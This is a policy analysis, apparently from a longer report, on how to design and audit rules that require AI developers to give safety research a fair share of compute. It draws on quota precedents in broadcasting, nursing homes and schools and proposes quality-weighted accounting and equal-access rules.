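In an interactive debugging session, waiting in the queue wastes the researcher's time. Suppose a researcher tests each change to a program with a ten-minute run on eight chips, then spends ten minutes reading the result and editing the code. That allows 24 tests in an eight-hour day, but only about seven if each run first waits fifty minutes in the queue. Each test still uses the same number of chip-hours, so the useful fraction looks perfect even though the researcher has done less than a third of the work. Most jobs at Acme were this size or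 smaller, with a median running time of two minutes.

Off-peak hours are worse still for debugging. About 40 percent of Acme's jobs failed, and errors in code or settings usually appeared near the beginning. If an overnight job crashes soon after it starts and its owner is asleep, the rest of the night is wasted. AI agents have probably reduced this problem, since an agent can read the error, correct a file name and restart the job. Even in 2023, Acme's developers estimated that using a language model to diagnose failures had cut their manual work on them by around 90 percent, though they did not consider this a rigorous measurement.

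A batch of independent evaluations loses little time to interruptions. If each question takes two minutes and the program stores every answer, an eviction destroys one minute of work on average. Reloading a small model takes another minute or so. With an eviction every two hours, the loss is under 2 percent. The main drawback is the wait for results, which matters when the company is about to release the model.

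Evaluations of agents can be very different, because a single task may take hours. If the team can't save both the agent and the computer environment it is working in, each eviction sends the task back to the start. By the exact formula given earlier, a one-hour task with an interruption every two hours takes 1.3 hours of chip time on average. A six-hour task takes 38 hours, so less than a sixth of that time produces a result. Evictions also bias the sample toward short tasks, which are more likely to finish. An evaluation that drops the unfinished tasks would provide little evidence about what the model does when it works for a long time.

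## Natural experiments: quotas met with low quality in other fields

Governments have set minimum quantities for broadcasters, nursing homes and schools, and outsiders can often observe quality in those fields too. Research on these rules shows how organizations cut corners and what happened when regulators wrote more detailed rules. It can't establish how often a quantity floor lowers quality, because researchers tend to study rules that have drawn complaints.

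### Children's television at dawn

The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the US broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to consider at each licence renewal how well a TV station had served children's educational needs. The FCC's first regulations, in 1991, set no minimum number of hours. Stations could count any programme that furthered a child's positive development "in any respect".

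Some stations relabelled entertainment as educational. Jordan's *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?* (2000) reports that evaluators found *The Jetsons* and *Power Rangers* on stations' lists of educational programmes. Other stations showed real educational programmes when few children were watching. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) cites studies finding that about 20 percent of educational programmes aired before 7 a.m. On weekdays, 1.3 million children were watching television at 6 a.m. and 5.1 million at 7 a.m. The FCC observed that early morning was "a less costly time" for stations to comply. Advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend, so a station loses a lot of revenue by showing a children's programme in the evening and very little by showing it at dawn.

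In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours of children's educational television a week, averaged over six months. Its staff would approve a station that met the guideline, while most others would have to persuade the full commission that they had served children in some other way. A programme counted in full only if it aired between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., ran at least weekly for at least half an hour, and had education as a significant purpose. The FCC had first proposed a 6 a.m. start but changed it after seeing viewing figures. It was much less strict about content, relying on stations' good faith and public complaints, and it declined to require educational advisers.

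Jordan's team at the Annenberg Public Policy Center studied ten commercial stations in Philadelphia in the 1999/2000 season. The stations aired 34 hours of educational programmes a week between them, and seven of the ten aired either 3 or 3.5 hours. The broadcasters' trade association had put the 1990 average at two hours, but earlier studies used different definitions, so it is hard to say how much of the 1999/2000 output was due to the guideline.

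At least one station moved a programme because of the time window. A Philadelphia station had been showing *Bloopy's Buddies*, for preschool children, at 6 a.m., and moved it later when it realized that the early slot didn't count towards the quota. Based on the weekday figures, moving a programme from 6 to 7 a.m. would nearly quadruple the number of children who might be watching.

The rule excluded the cheapest hours, but stations mostly chose the next cheapest, and many programmes aired just inside the limit. In Jordan's listings, 10 of the 34 hours fell between 7 and 8 a.m., the first of the fifteen permitted hours of the day. Mornings accounted for 81 percent of the total and weekday afternoons for 7 percent, while no programmes aired in prime time. Yet at 10 p.m., when the window closed, an average of 13 million children were still watching television, about two and a half times as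 many as at 7 a.m. on a weekday. More than a third of the educational programmes were for preteens and teenagers, who could have watched in the evening.

Some of the slots were also interruptible. The CBS station moved two Saturday programmes sixteen times each in 26 weeks to make room for sport. The substitute slot for one of them was 5 a.m., which was outside the window. The FCC had allowed CBS to reschedule the programmes, but only to qualifying hours.

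The guideline did not visibly improve the programmes. Jordan's team rated 23 percent of episodes as minimally educational and 20 percent as highly educational. In the two previous years the highly educational share had been 28.6 and 33 percent. The advocacy group Children Now looked at 90 stations in 2008 and found that one in eight programmes was highly educational and almost a quarter were minimally so, according to Youth Today. Sixty percent of the stations aired only the minimum three hours. The two studies used different scales, so the figures for 2000 and 2008 are not strictly comparable, but both found that stations were still airing minimally educational programmes.

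In 2019 the FCC moved the start of the window back to 6 a.m. The FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019) cites data showing that 11.5 million children used a television between 6 and 7 a.m. in an average week. That figure includes children who watched on only one morning, while the 1996 figures counted children watching at a particular time, so it doesn't show that the dawn audience had grown ninefold. More importantly, children had largely stopped watching broadcast television. Their average viewing fell from 115 minutes a day in 2000 to 37 in 2017. The broadcasters' association, which wanted looser rules, said that by then 95 percent of the audience for these programmes on NBC and CBS stations was over 18. An hour of programming might meet every condition in the 1996 definition and reach hardly any children. A compute rule that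 named a particular chip could go out of date in the same way, and probably faster.

Outsiders could check the quality of children's television without the stations' help, which is an important difference from compute. Schedules were public and ratings companies measured the audience. Judging the content took more work. For the 2008 study, students scored three episodes of each programme on six criteria, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. When producers ignored Jordan's requests for episodes, the team taped the programmes off the air, which outsiders cannot do with an AI company's job queue.

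### Canadian songs outside the rush hour

Canada requires commercial radio stations to play a minimum share of Canadian songs. In the 1990s the minimum was 30 percent of popular music over the week, but only 25 percent on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (1998), also wanted a "reasonably even" distribution and a "significant presence" at peak times, but it had never defined either phrase. A station that played the same number of songs every hour could have kept to 25 percent during the working day and made up the difference by playing about 35 percent in the evenings and at weekends.

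Record companies complained that stations concentrated Canadian music in those quieter hours. The CRTC's own study found that some stations played less of it at peak times, especially during the morning drive to work. Broadcasters replied that evening listeners were often younger and bought more records. If so, a new band might have gained more from a smaller evening audience than from a larger morning one.

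Stations also played Canadian music between midnight and 6 a.m., when the quota did not apply. In the CRTC's sample of ten stations, the five in Toronto averaged 28 percent Canadian content overnight and the five in Montreal averaged 38 percent. A station that played Canadian songs only to meet the quota would have played very few in those hours. The quota may have influenced song choices all day, or listeners may not have minded Canadian songs much. Either way, the shift away from peak hours was probably modest.

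Later in 1998 the CRTC raised the weekly quota for Canadian songs to 35 percent and applied the same figure to weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Stations could no longer make up for a low daytime share by playing more Canadian songs in the evening. They could still play fewer during the morning commute and more at midday, because the CRTC had rejected a proposal to measure compliance every three hours, and hourly at peak times. It did not want to regulate programming over such short periods. It also decided that only songs played in full would count.

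Stations can also meet a song quota by repeating the same few songs. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (2025) says the rules force stations either to play music that interests audiences less or "to overplay the Canadian selections they do like". The association is arguing for lighter regulation, but broadcasters made a similar point in 1998. Repetition may suit listeners, but it does little for musicians whom stations haven't yet played.

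One possible remedy was to give songs by new artists extra credit. The music industry objected that stations would then need fewer Canadian songs to meet the quota, and the CRTC agreed. It accepted that trade-off for television, where an hour of Canadian drama shown between 7 and 11 p.m. could count as 1.25 to 1.5 hours, according to a CRTC fact sheet.

The CRTC considered the radio quotas important to the success of the Canadian music industry. This is weak evidence, because the CRTC was judging its own policy and had no comparison with a Canada without quotas, but the benefit is plausible. Compliance was also easy to check. A song generally qualified as Canadian if it met two criteria from a short list, such as who performed it and who wrote the music, and anyone could monitor what a station played. A log of AI jobs could be as detailed as a record of songs played, but the company itself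 would write it.

### Staffing minimums in nursing homes

Many US states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. Registered nurses have the most training and the highest pay, followed by licensed practical nurses and then aides. If a rule counts all their hours equally, homes can comply most cheaply by hiring aides.

Suppose a nursing home gives each resident one hour of licensed nursing a day at $40 an hour and two hours of aides' time at $20 an hour, for a total of $80. A new rule requires 3.15 hours, 5 percent more than now. The home could add 0.15 hours of aides' time for $3. It could also cut licensed nursing to 0.9 hours and raise aides' time to 2.25 hours, which would add only $1. The second option meets the rule but reduces licensed nursing by 10 percent.

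Chen and Grabowski, in *Intended and Unintended Consequences*, found a similar pattern in California and Ohio. Minimum staffing standards raised total nursing hours per resident by 5 percent on average, but nursing homes used a less skilled mix of nursing staff. They also cut indirect care staff, whom the rules did not count. Even so, inspectors issued fewer citations for severe deficiencies. The standards appear to have worked, presumably because residents gained more from the additional hours than they lost from the less skilled mix.

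*Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) found less encouraging results. The nursing homes that had been furthest below the new staffing minimum had to add the most staff, so they should have improved the most if more staff meant better care. Aides' hours rose by 10 percent on average and by up to 30 percent at some homes, but the paper found no effect on patients' outcomes or the homes' overall quality. The two studies used different measures, and a rule could prevent some of the worst failures without changing average outcomes.

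A third study, *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, used national data from 1996 to 2005 to compare rules that counted different kinds of staff. Where states raised the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour per resident per day, the quality of care rose by 25 percent, mainly because the worst homes improved. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around them. This is the best evidence here for specifying quality in the rule itself, but licensed nurses also cost more per hour than aides, so part of the difference may have come from the additional spending.

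Skill requirements also need enforcement. Federal rules require nursing homes to have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day, yet over half of homes broke this rule on at least one day in 2018, and 7 percent broke it on at least 30 days, according to the Economic Policy Institute. That year the responsible federal agency announced that it would lower the public star ratings of homes that didn't comply, as *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* describes.

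Staffing minimums do not seem to have ruined the industry. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, reports on a March 2026 study by Rachel Werner and colleagues, who found that state mandates between 2010 and 2023 raised staffing with little effect on homes' finances and closures.

Of these cases, nursing homes are the most similar to a compute floor, because the provider chooses among more and less productive hours that all count the same. The cuts in indirect care staff also suggest that a developer required to spend more on safety compute could save money on the engineers who keep the safety team's experiments running, without lowering its compute share.

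Nursing homes are easier to inspect than AI developers, however. Inspectors can visit and look at the residents, and researchers can compare health outcomes across hundreds of homes. Safety research has no comparable outcome that an outsider could measure at every developer. An outside authority also licenses nurses, whereas a developer decides for itself which model is its best and whether to disclose that it exists.

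### Class sizes in California

In 1996 California passed a law to reduce average class sizes from kindergarten through third grade. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that the state spent more than $1 billion a year in the late 1990s to bring classes down from 30 pupils to 20. An experiment in Tennessee had already shown that a large reduction in class size in the early grades improved achievement.

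Smaller classes need more teachers. A school with 600 pupils needs 20 teachers for classes of 30 and 30 for classes of 20. *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2002) notes that California had to add thousands of new teachers, which was likely to be hardest for schools in poor communities that already had trouble finding staff.

Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, separated the two effects by using year-to-year differences in class size, which came partly from the programme and partly from changes in enrolment. Smaller classes raised achievement in mathematics and reading. But the share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification also rose, which reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many disadvantaged and minority pupils. An earlier version, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller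 Classes and Teacher Quality?*, found that weaker teaching cancelled part, and in some cases all, of the gain in schools with mostly Black pupils.

The size of the two effects depends on how many classes get a new teacher. Let g be what a pupil gains from a smaller class, and t what a pupil loses by having a new teacher instead of an experienced one. If a share n of classes gets a new teacher, the average gain is

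g − nt.

In the school with 600 pupils, ten of the 30 teachers are additional. If all ten are new and the original 20 stay, n is one third, and the average pupil gains as long as t is less than three times g. If five of the original teachers leave for openings elsewhere and the school replaces them with beginners, n rises to one half, and the average pupil gains only if t is less than twice g. Where the two effects cancelled out, nt was equal to g. Whenever t is larger than g, the pupils of new teachers are worse off than they would have been in a large class with an experienced teacher, even if the average pupil gains.

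A TV station that shows children's programmes at dawn chooses a cheap input to save money, but a school in this position may want experienced teachers and be unable to find them, because every other school in the state is hiring at the same time. AI developers could face a similar shortage. Raising safety research from about 4 percent of compute to 25 percent would require many more people who can plan and run good experiments, and experienced safety researchers may be harder to obtain than chips. The average quality of a developer's safety research could fall even if the developer supplied excellent hardware.

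An experiment in a few schools can raise achievement without the strain on teacher supply that a statewide programme inevitably causes. For the same reason, a pilot floor of 5 percent might go well yet reveal little about a floor of 25 percent.

Outsiders could measure this trade-off because schools recorded each teacher's experience and certification, and pupils took comparable tests. Safety teams have no standard test of what they learn in a year. The drop in teacher quality in California was also partly temporary, because new teachers who stayed gained experience. Old chips instead fall further behind newer ones every year.

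## Accounting design: weighting compute by its quality

Canada's regulator gave extra credit for evening drama. A compute floor could do the reverse and count an hour of low-quality compute as less than one hour. Multiplying raw hours by a quality weight would convert them into standard units of useful research input. A developer could still give its safety team old chips or interruptible time, but it would have to give more of them to meet the floor.

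### The formula

Credited input is a sum over every kind of hour that the safety team uses:

C = h₁w₁u₁m₁ + h₂w₂u₂m₂ + …

Here h is the number of hours of each kind, w is the chip's output relative to a reference chip, u is the fraction of those hours that is useful, and m is the productivity of the team's model relative to the developer's best internal model. An uninterrupted hour on the reference chip with the best model counts as one unit. In the invented cluster, 1,000 interruptible hours on old chips with a model half as productive count as 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 140 units.

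The developer still wants to comply as cheaply as it can, so it now chooses the hours with the lowest cost per credited unit. If the weights match real productivity, those hours are also the cheapest way to supply the research, and a regulator has no reason to object to old chips. The useful fraction also removes the reward for wasted chip-hours. In the earlier example of a week-long run on 1,024 chips, evictions raised the chip-hours from 187,000 to 215,000 without producing any more research. With an accurate u, both versions of the run earn about 172,000 units.

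If a floor is set as a share of total compute, the total should be weighted in the same way as the safety team's compute. Meta's highest-priority runs made progress about 90 percent of the time. If the invented cluster as a whole had a useful fraction of 0.9, it would do 684,000 equivalents of useful work a month, not 760,000. A regulator who discounted only the safety team's compute for interruptions, and asked for 152,000 equivalents (20 percent of 760,000), would in effect be asking for 22 percent. The example below ignores this and assumes that guaranteed hours are entirely useful.

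### The invented developer under weighted floors

Under a floor of 20 percent of raw hours, the invented developer could comply for $300,000 a month. Suppose the regulator now wants 20 percent of the cluster's capacity, which is 152,000 new-chip equivalents. The cheapest way to comply depends on what the rule weights:

| What the rule weights | Cheapest hours that comply | Monthly cost | Real share of capacity | Real share with a model half as productive |
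|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200,000 old, interruptible | $300,000 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Chips | 380,000 old, interruptible | $570,000 | 14% | 7% |
| Chips and interruptions | 400,000 old, interruptible, and 40,000 new | $840,000 | 20% | 10% |

Weighting hours by chip type alone nearly doubles the safety team's useful compute, from 56,000 to 106,400 equivalents. But the rule still counts an interruptible old-chip hour as a full 0.4 of a unit, so the developer pays $3.75 per unit instead of the $6 that guaranteed time costs on either chip. Once the rule also accounts for interruptions, all 400,000 old-chip hours earn only 112,000 units, and the developer has to add 40,000 hours on new chips. The safety team then gets a real 20 percent, provided its work suits the old chips, although giving it every old chip in the cluster may look like the treatment OpenAI's safety team complained of.

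The hours in the bottom row would still comply if the developer gave the team a model half as productive, because that rule doesn't account for models. If the rule gave the weaker model a weight of 0.5, the developer would have to supply twice as many equivalents. It would need 192,000 new-chip hours in addition to the old ones, for a total of $1,752,000, so withholding the better model would cost it $912,000 a month. A safety team can use a model without taking it away from anyone else, so a developer would normally withhold it for secrecy or security, which would have to be worth more than $912,000 a month to the developer.

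Setting a weight too high does more harm in this example than setting it too low. Suppose the rule credits interruptible time at 0.7 when the true useful fraction is 0.5. The developer supplies the same hours, but the team gets only 120,000 equivalents, or 16 percent of capacity, instead of 152,000. At $6 each, the shortfall is worth $192,000. If the rule instead credits the time at 0.5 when the true fraction is 0.7, interruptible old chips cost $7.50 per credited unit, so the developer switches to guaranteed hours at $6. The team gets its full 152,000 equivalents, and the developer pays $912,000 instead of $840,000, an extra $72,000. A regulator who is unsure of a weight should probably set it low, at least when the developer has better hours to switch to.

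### Weights from benchmarks

The simplest source for a chip's weight is the manufacturer's specification sheet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and it works across manufacturers. That matters for a company like Anthropic, because Epoch estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's chips, measured by power, at the end of 2025.

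Weighting chips by arithmetic ignores the other things they do. Epoch gives the H200 the same weight as the H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it 1.4 times as fast, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The GB200 and GB300 also get about the same weight by 8-bit arithmetic, even though the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens in the test described earlier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as properties that an inspector could measure, but measuring them does not determine how much each should count.

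Running a standard set of jobs on each chip would show how the chips compare on those jobs. SemiAnalysis already measures the H100's inference speed every day with several serving programs, and a regulator could choose jobs that resemble safety research, such as a long agent task or a batch of short questions. The scheduler's records are the obvious source for the useful fraction of chip time. If they were missing, an auditor who knew how often jobs lost their chips could estimate the fraction with the Young–Daly formula.

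Models are harder to weight by benchmark. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index as a measure of capability, but a model that scores 160 is not 80 percent as productive as one that scores 200. Somebody has to decide how large a drop in score halves productivity. If it is 10 points, a model 10 points behind gets a weight of 0.5, and if it is 30 points, the same model gets 0.79.

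### Weights from prices

A chip's market rent combines all its properties into one number, to the extent that customers care about them. *Three Tiers of Intelligence Factory* (2026), by CCIR, a little-known publisher of compute prices, reports rents for April 2026. Its middle tier of providers charged $2.33 an hour for an A100 and $3.59 for an H100, which would give the A100 a weight of 0.65 relative to the H100. The cheapest tier charged $1.07 and $2.69, which would give a weight of 0.40. Weighting by arithmetic speed would give a little under a third. CCIR describes its rates as already adjusted for productivity, so plain rents may give other ratios, but the choice of provider clearly matters, since the hourly price of an H100 alone ranged from $2.69 to $6.52.

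Epoch estimated OpenAI's stock of chips in two ways, one based on the electrical power the company disclosed and the other on prices and its spending on cloud services. For the end of 2025, the power method gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the spending method gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they gave 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third, though the error ranges overlapped. Prices can therefore serve as a rough check on other measurements.

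Weights equal to opportunity cost would have the same effect as the spending floor discussed earlier, because every kind of compute hour would cost the same per credited unit. The developer would gain nothing from dilution. It would also have no reason to choose hours that suited the safety team, but it could let the team choose at no extra cost.

But only the developer knows its opportunity cost. If a company charges its own teams for chip time, its internal prices might be closer to opportunity cost than market rents are. The company sets those prices, though, so it could raise the charge for old chips and earn more credit for the same hours. This would involve no real expense, since the money only moves between its departments. Prices from an internal auction would be harder to manipulate, as long as capability teams had to bid for the same hours with limited budgets. None of this helps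 with an unreleased model, which has no market price.

### Quality-adjusted price indices

Government statisticians have long had a similar problem with computers. Suppose a computer costs $1,000 in two successive years, but the second year's machine does twice as much. Statisticians who adjust for quality count one new machine as two old ones, so their index shows that the price of computing has halved, while an unadjusted index would show no change.

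In practice the statisticians rarely have a single measure of how much a machine does. Many use a hedonic regression, which fits the prices of many machines to their characteristics. A simple version is

ln p = a + b₁ ln(speed) + b₂ ln(memory) + dₜ.

The coefficient b₁ is the percentage by which the price rises when speed rises by one percent, and dₜ measures how prices change over time for a machine with fixed characteristics. The same coefficients give a quality weight. If b₁ is 0.8, a chip with 0.4 times the reference chip's speed and the same memory has a weight of 0.4^0.8, or 0.48. The US national accounts have used an index of this kind for computers since 1985.

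Economists have spent decades converting changing mixes of hardware into standard units and debating the details. The precedent is weaker in one respect. The prices behind a computer index come from many buyers and sellers, hardly any of whom care about the index's value. A handful of AI developers own or rent a large share of the relevant chips, and they would know that their compliance costs depended on the weights.

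### Weights from research output

The most direct method is to measure research performance. If an older model needed twice as many hours on the same chips to match the agents' score in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment, its weight for that problem would be 0.5. Repeating the test with a scheduler interrupting the agents at random would measure the useful fraction in the same way.

Few safety problems have a score, however, and the results of a team's ordinary work are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on how the team uses its compute. For example, researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI looked at o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model that they think started from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and together with longer reasoning it raised the score on a test of hard science questions from 48 to 77 percent. They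 estimate that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the score. A weight based on a safety team's results would reward the developer for the team's good ideas and penalize it for the team's failures. The weight should measure only the quality of the compute the developer supplied, which requires running the same task on different kinds of compute.

A cheaper approach is to offer researchers swaps. If a team would trade 1,000 interruptible old-chip hours for 300 guaranteed new-chip hours, but not for 250, each old hour has a weight between 0.25 and 0.3 of a new one. The swaps would have to be real, because researchers answering a survey would have a reason to understate the value of the hours they had.

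### What a verified disclosure would record

Applying any of these weights requires records. The verified compute disclosures that Lifland proposed on 10 November 2026 could supply some of those records, and Dean and Larsen published a detailed method a week later.

The company would log every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type, time window, and the employee or customer responsible. For inference jobs it would also log the model and the number of tokens, and for research jobs the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from the rest, and weight each job by what Dean and Larsen call its "quality-adjusted GPU-hours". The adjustment covers only differences between chips, so it supplies w in the formula above, but not u or m.

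Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting shares, its methods, the conversion ratios, and an estimate of the error rate. It would also have to list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want these reports to move as soon as possible into financial filings or another channel with real liability for false statements. They expect that a chief executive and board facing that liability would do a lot of checking themselves.

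An auditor with this database could easily see that a safety team had older chips, but the public could not, because the published report gives conversion ratios and total shares without breaking down chips by use. Both could see idle chips, which have their own category. The model field is blank for research jobs, but an auditor could detect some older models by following the links to see which model's agents had launched an experiment, or by checking the code to see which model the experiment studied. The auditor could also work out roughly how many chips a job had from its GPU-hours and time window. For example, a job that used 96,000 GPU-hours in one week averaged about 570 chips. The log would not show whether fast links connected them.

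The log also doesn't record queue priority, which is a bigger gap. If a job ran in several separate stretches, an auditor could not tell whether it had lost its chips, crashed, or stopped because the researcher went home. Nor does the log record when the researcher submitted the job, so a three-week wait would leave no trace. These gaps would be easy to fill. In a study of its clusters, Meta counted how many jobs finished, failed or lost their chips to a higher priority, so at least one large company's records already distinguish these cases. With the submission time, the priority level, the reason each stretch ended and the time of the last save, an auditor could calculate the useful fraction for each job, though waiting time would still need a separate figure.

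Dean and Larsen estimate that the error could be about 6 percent even if companies were trying hard to cheat. The estimate assumes auditing measures beyond the logging and publication described here, because they consider logging and publication too weak on their own to withstand that pressure. They also say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The effect on a safety floor depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. If it is 6 percent of each reported figure, a true safety share of 25 percent could be reported as 23.5 to 26.5 percent. If it is 6 percent of the company's total compute, the same share could be reported as 19 to 31 percent, and a company with a true share of 4 percent could report 10 percent.

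Even the larger error would be small compared with the disagreement over chip weights. In the company with H100s and GB300s, the safety team had a quarter of all chip-hours, which was 12 percent of capacity measured by arithmetic and 1.3 percent measured by Epoch's index for agents. An auditor who verified every hour in the database could still certify a share nine times too high.

### Weights that go out of date

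Chip weights need frequent revision. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The H100 is the usual unit of measurement, but by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026).

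A new chip without a proper weight is a bigger problem than the use of an old chip as the unit. Suppose the invented developer adds 200,000 hours a month on a chip that does 2.5 times the work of its present new chips. If the rule counts these hours at 1 until somebody tests the chip, the cluster appears to have a capacity of 960,000 equivalents, and the 152,000 for safety research appears to be 16 percent of it. The true capacity is 1,260,000, so the true share is 12 percent. A rule could avoid this error by using a weight based on the chip's specification sheet until a measured one is ready.

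The US national accounts had a related problem. For years, they valued output at the prices of a single base year. Computing power had been expensive in that year, so the accounts overstated growth once computers became cheap and plentiful. In 1996, statisticians switched to weights that change every year. A compute rule could update its weights every quarter, especially if companies are already publishing conversion ratios every two weeks.

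The weights assigned to models would go out of date even sooner. The formula partly avoids this by comparing each model with the developer's current best, so the safety team's weight drops automatically when a stronger model arrives. The rule therefore needs a definition of the arrival date. If it is the date of public release, a company could use a new model internally for months while its safety team worked with the previous one at full credit. The date of first internal use outside testing would be better, and it could be found in the log of internal inference.

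### One chip, several values

No single chip weight is right for both a training run and a team of agents. Epoch's index for agents gives an H100 very little weight compared with a GB300, but H100s are still useful. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the H100's generation as of December 2025.

The spread may well grow. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some newer designs keep the model's data in memory on the chip itself, so their performance can't be judged well by the speed of separate memory, which limits most current AI chips. Other designs use an entire silicon wafer or build one model into the hardware. A formula fitted to today's chips could be badly wrong for all of these designs.

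A regulator could set separate weights for training, agents and short requests. The hypothetical developer might then get good credit for old chips that evaluate small models and very little for old chips that run agents, which is the right incentive. But each additional category creates another boundary to argue about. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities of this sort create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds. They also want accounting standards not to discourage responsible work on risks, but a weight that is too low for a particular job can discourage it. A researcher who is debugging a small program may be just as productive on an old chip as on a new one. If an hour on the old chip earned a credit of only 0.4, the developer would have a reason to move that researcher to a new chip and waste it.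 An auditor could probably police only about three or four broad categories.

### When hours cannot replace a model

The formula treats a model half as productive as though twice the hours would make up for it, and Gan suggests that this is too lenient. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research is

pace = φ × (compute)^ε,

where φ is the productivity of the research model and ε is less than one. With Gan's baseline of ε = ½, halving the compute cuts the pace to 71 percent, but halving φ cuts it to 50 percent. A team with the weaker model would need four times the compute to keep up. The right weight on its hours is then m^(1/ε), or 0.25. With a weight of 0.5, the developer would supply twice the hours and the research would still run at only 71 percent of the intended pace.

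At the stricter weight, the hypothetical developer would need 608,000 equivalents, or 80 percent of its cluster, to comply with the weaker model, so the rule would in practice ban withholding the better model. A six-month lag would have a much smaller effect. By the earlier estimates, it reduces a researcher's output by 12 to 23 percent, which gives a weight of 0.77 to 0.59 at ε = ½. These figures rest on an assumption about capability research, and safety research may respond more or less strongly to extra compute.

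For some work, no amount of compute on a weaker model can replace access to a stronger one. A team testing whether m6-preview will exceed its instructions can't use m5 instead, while a theorist may barely notice which model is available. Discussions of how to slow AI progress usually treat compute and model access separately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) treat limits on compute and limits on the age of models as separate policies, and think that combining them would be best, leaving politics aside. A floor could likewise weight models as research tools and have a separate rule for access to the newest model as an object of study.

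### The developer holds the data

Nearly all the figures in the formula come from the company that has to comply. Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that the visible compute is allocated as claimed and that no other compute is hidden. The second check matters for a safety floor because hiding capability compute shrinks the total and so inflates the safety share. If the invented developer concealed 160,000 equivalents of capability work, perhaps on another firm's servers, the visible total would fall to 600,000, and a true safety share of 20 percent would appear as 25 percent.

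Dean and Larsen consider external compute and misclassified capability work among the most worrying ways to cheat, partly because a company can do both without lying outright. They recommend that each report state that the company is doing neither. Better technology might eventually let inspectors verify workloads without trusting the company's logs, but the tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). For now, an auditor would depend on scheduler access and staff interviews. Safety researchers would be useful to interview because they know how long they waited for chips and have no reason to hide it unless they fear for their jobs.

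The conversion ratios are a subtler weakness, because a company can choose a generous weight for old chips and defend it in good faith. Suppose the invented developer runs safety research on 200,000 old-chip hours and capability research on 400,000 new-chip hours, and uses the rest for customers. The reported shares depend on the weight of an old-chip hour:

| Weight of an old-chip hour | Reported safety share | Reported capability share |
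|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 58.8% |
| 0.4 (true) | 10.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.6 | 14.3% | 47.6% |
| 1.0 (raw hours) | 20.0% | 40.0% |

A higher weight on old chips increases both the credit for each use of them and the total compute from which every share is calculated. A use's reported share rises if it has a larger share of the old chips than of total compute, and falls if it has a smaller one. Here, safety research runs on old chips and capability research does not, so setting the weight too high makes the company look more careful by overstating its safety share and understating its capability share. Too high a weight also loosens any percentage cap on capability research. Dean and Larsen discuss a 15 percent cap, which would allow the invented developer 114,000 equivalents of capability work at the true weight and 126,000 at a weight of 0.6.

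A company has no reason to choose a favorable weight if every team has the same mix of chips, because the weight then cancels out of every share. Where the mixes differ, an auditor could report both the safety share and the capability share at the lowest plausible weight for old chips. In the example, with 0.2 as that weight, the shares would be 5.9 and 58.8 percent. The company could improve both by moving its safety team to newer chips.

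## Rule design: giving safety teams equal access

A weighted floor works only if the regulator knows roughly what an hour on an old chip, or with an old model, is worth. An equal-access rule gives the safety team the same mix of chips, the same models and the same queue priority as other teams, so nobody has to estimate those values.

### A share of every kind of hour

The simplest rule gives the safety team a fixed share of each chip generation at each priority level, instead of a share of the total. In the hypothetical cluster, 20 percent of each chip type at normal priority is 120,000 new-chip hours and 80,000 old-chip hours. The old-chip hours are equivalent to 32,000 new-chip hours, so the team gets the equivalent of 152,000 new-chip hours, or 20 percent of the cluster's 760,000.

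The regulator doesn't need to know that an old chip does 0.4 of a new one's work. If H is the number of hours of each kind in the cluster and w is what each is worth, the team's share of useful capacity is

(0.2H₁w₁ + 0.2H₂w₂ + …) / (H₁w₁ + H₂w₂ + …) = 0.2,

whatever the weights are. This also holds when the weights depend on the job. In the earlier company with H100s and GB300s, a safety team with a quarter of each chip type would have 25 percent of both the arithmetic capacity and the capacity to run agents, instead of 12 and 1.3 percent.

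The equal-access rule stops a developer from relying on old chips or interruptible time to meet the floor. It also avoids the need to set weights, but it costs the hypothetical developer $912,000 a month, $72,000 more than an accurately weighted floor, because the weighted floor allows more of the cheap interruptible hours.

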